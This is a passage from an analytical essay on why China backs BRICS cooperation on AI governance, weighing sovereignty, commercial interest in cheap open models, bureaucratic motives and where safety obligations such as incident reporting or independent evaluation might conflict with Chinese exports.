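A defensive version of this explanation fits better. China may care more about not being bound by other countries' rules than about making them follow its own. Agonnoude and colleagues argue that BRICS works by "overlapping consensus", in which each member accepts a principle because it can interpret the principle to suit itself. Vague language is then useful because every government can sign it and keep its own laws.

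### Where the motives agree and conflict

These explanations are often compatible. Cheap open models bring Chinese companies more users, reduce other countries' dependence on American suppliers and let foreign regulators examine the software.

Different parts of the Chinese government may also support the same proposal for different reasons. The industry ministry's researchers help exporters, the internet regulator worries about content and stability, and diplomats want allies at the UN. Jiang and colleagues treat development, influence and security as joint reasons for BRICS cooperation.

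Commercial interests best explain what China has provided to BRICS. Rivalry over rules also helps explain the treaty and the headquarters in Shanghai. Concern about severe risks is most visible in the talks with Washington and in voluntary guidance for Chinese companies.

The motives conflict when safety would require China to give up sales or secrecy, which could happen if it had to withhold a dangerous open model or report an incident. Beijing's response to South Africa's proposal would be informative because independent evaluation could make AI safer but also delay Chinese exports and give other governments some influence over Chinese models.
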